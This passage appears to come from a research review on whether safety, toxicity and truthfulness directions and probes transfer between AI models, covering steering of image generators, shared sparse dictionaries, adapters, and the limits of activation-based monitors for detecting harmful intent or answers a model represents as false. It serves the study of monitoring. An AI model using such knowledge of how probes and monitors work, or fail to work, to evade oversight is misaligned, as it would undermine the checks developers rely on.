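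Syed's outcome measure also limits what the study can show about misalignment. It counted a deceptive answer as good if it contained no code, and a helpful answer as bad if it contained an unnecessary line of code. The prompts included 30 harmless or neutral questions and 15 about coding. The direction v would also include the habit of writing code. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the four families share a feature for harmful intent.

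### From language models to image generators

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, transferred safety directions from language models to image generators. They started with 1,000 pairs of prompts that describe nearly the same scene with and without unsafe content, such as violence. They computed the safety direction as the average difference between a language model's activations on the safe and unsafe versions. They then mapped it into the generator's text encoder, which converts a prompt into activations that the rest of the generator uses. They built the map from 27,000 harmless texts, so the method needed no unsafe examples for the generator. They also rescaled the mapped direction to suit the typical size of the encoder's activations, which guards against the excessive lengths that probably affected Syed's transfers.

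They then gave each generator 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and counted how many images at least one of two automatic detectors flagged. The table shows the results for directions carried from Llama 3.1 8B with a ridge regression map:

| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 28.6% | 38.4% | 30.4% |
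| The encoder's own safety direction | 8.5% | 9.6% | 16.3% | 9.1% |
| Direction carried from Llama | 11.0% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| Random direction | 28.1% | 29.9% | 22.2% | 17.1% |

The carried direction worked almost as well as the encoder's own in all four generators. The random direction had little effect in the two Flux models, so the transfer there was specific. But it achieved 76% of the carried direction's reduction in Qwen-Image and 67% in Z-Image-Turbo, so both of those transfers would fail Syed's test.

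Image quality also helps distinguish targeted steering from disruption. Qwen-Image scored 0.332 without steering, 0.319 with the carried direction and 0.279 with the random one on a measure of how well images match harmless prompts. The carried direction removed more unsafe images than the random one and did much less damage, which is evidence that its effect was partly targeted even in Qwen-Image. The difference was smaller in Z-Image-Turbo, which scored 0.319, 0.287 and 0.274 under the same three conditions. Maps that only rotate the space usually reduced the share of flagged images further, to 0.2% in Z-Image-Turbo with the direction from Llama, but the images became much worse, as they would under general disruption.

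Poppi and colleagues report no perpendicular or wrong-source controls. Transferring a direction for an unrelated concept, such as sentiment, would show whether the map tends to produce effective directions regardless of content. The transfer is also less surprising than it sounds, because it is between two models that process text. Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo both use encoders from the Qwen family. The safety direction changes the description that the rest of the generator receives, so the results don't show how the generator represents unsafe content while producing an image.

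### Shared dictionaries and adapters

Mapping directly between pairs of models becomes impractical as the number of models grows, since ten models need 90 maps, counting both directions. Connecting each model once to a common space avoids this. The earliest version for language models is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of several models together. For each piece of text, it computes one set of coefficients, one per dictionary entry, and each model has its own directions for turning them back into its activations. Researchers mostly use crosscoders to find differences between a model and its fine-tuned version, because an entry that only one model uses represents something the other lacks. A crosscoder can't show whether encoding two models separately would activate the same entries, because it computes the coefficients jointly.

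Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, gave each model its own encoder so that it can choose entries alone. For model m, the dictionary approximates the activation as

h_m ≈ f₁d₁ₘ + f₂d₂ₘ + …

where the numbering of the entries is common to all models, but the direction dᵢₘ of entry i belongs to model m. During training, the coefficients computed from one model also have to reconstruct the activations of the others. The dictionary had 32,768 entries, of which 128 could be active at a time, and it covered four models with between 1 and 2 billion weights from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families.

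When each model selected its 128 entries independently, an average of about 59 were common to all four models. Independent random selections would almost never have even one in common. For a typical entry, two models shared 37 of the 50 places in the text where it was most active, compared with 15 for separately trained dictionaries whose entries were paired afterwards. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variance as separate ones did, and far more than a crosscoder trained for comparison.

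In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) use a shared space without a sparse dictionary. They give each model one adapter that translates its activations into the space and another that translates them back. They trained the space on models from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families, froze it, and then connected a fifth model, OLMo 2 7B, by training only its two adapters.

To measure overlap between models, the researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on the shared space, with 32 active features per text. The sets of active features in two models had a Jaccard index of 0.59 to 0.61, so about 24 of the 32 features were the same. Pairs that included OLMo overlapped as much as the others, although the researchers had not used OLMo to build the space or train the autoencoder. Probes trained on the first four models also worked on OLMo without adjustment, with an average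 AUROC of 0.959 over nine properties.

Not all of those properties are good tests. The toxicity probe scored 1.000 on OLMo, but its toxic examples were online comments and its non-toxic ones were news articles, so it could have reached that score by distinguishing comments from articles. The sentiment probe's 0.968 is more convincing because its positive and negative examples came from the same collection of film reviews.

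The overlap figures also come from models that were likely to agree. Before training, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate model to a Llama model and checked how often the map picked out the matching text among 4,096. They kept only models whose maps succeeded more than half the time. Every score was either at least 90% or at most 5%, so some models were almost impossible to match this way. An auditor couldn't assume that a new model would be compatible.

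### Three claims about a shared feature

When researchers say that two models share a feature, they may mean that they can translate the feature from one model to the other, that each model learns it on its own, or that both models use it in the same way. Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the others.

A map can translate a feature that the second model never formed. Suppose model A has a single feature for personal insults, while model B represents rudeness and references to a person separately. A linear map can add B's two directions to produce a working detector of insults in B, although nothing in B combines them. Joint training can make the models look even more alike, because it rewards the encoders for agreeing. Ognev and colleagues tested a smaller version of their experiment without the requirement that one model's coefficients reconstruct the others. The median correlation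 between the models' coefficients for the same entry fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the overlap in their most active places halved, so the training method had clearly added to the agreement, though it didn't account for all of it.

Separately trained dictionaries, such as those that matched in 15 of 50 places, provide better evidence that models form features on their own. That figure probably understates the agreement, because sparse autoencoders trained on the same model differ between seeds. But even a perfect match wouldn't establish convergence, because these models' training corpora probably overlap. None of these studies measured how well a direction transfers between two copies of one model trained from different seeds. That measurement would show how much of the loss in transfer is due to the change of family.

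The evidence that models use shared features in the same way is weaker. Ognev and colleagues scored each labelled entry by its effect on a model's output. The scores correlated at only 0.48 between models, and the researchers conclude that each model computes with the shared entries partly in its own way. Kim and colleagues translated activations from the middle of one model and used another model's upper layers to finish the prediction. The translated activations carried the content of the text, but the results followed the model that supplied the upper layers. When Llama processed a question about the model's identity and Qwen completed the answer, the answer began "I am Qwen".

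A monitor that only reads activations can use a transferred probe if it separates harmful from harmless text in the new model, even if the model doesn't use the same direction. It is harder to detect when a model gives an answer it represents as false. The TruthfulQA labels record whether an answer is true, so a probe can learn to recognize true answers without detecting whether the model represents them as true. The model must also have formed that representation unaided. For steering, researchers also have to compare the model's response to the direction with its response to random directions, and repeat the test in each new model.

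Testing a probe transferred from another model requires labelled examples from the new model, preferably ones that differ only in the property of interest. With enough of these examples, a researcher could train a new probe instead. Transferring a probe therefore saves the most work when labelled examples are scarce, or when developers would rather not collect and share harmful material for every new model.
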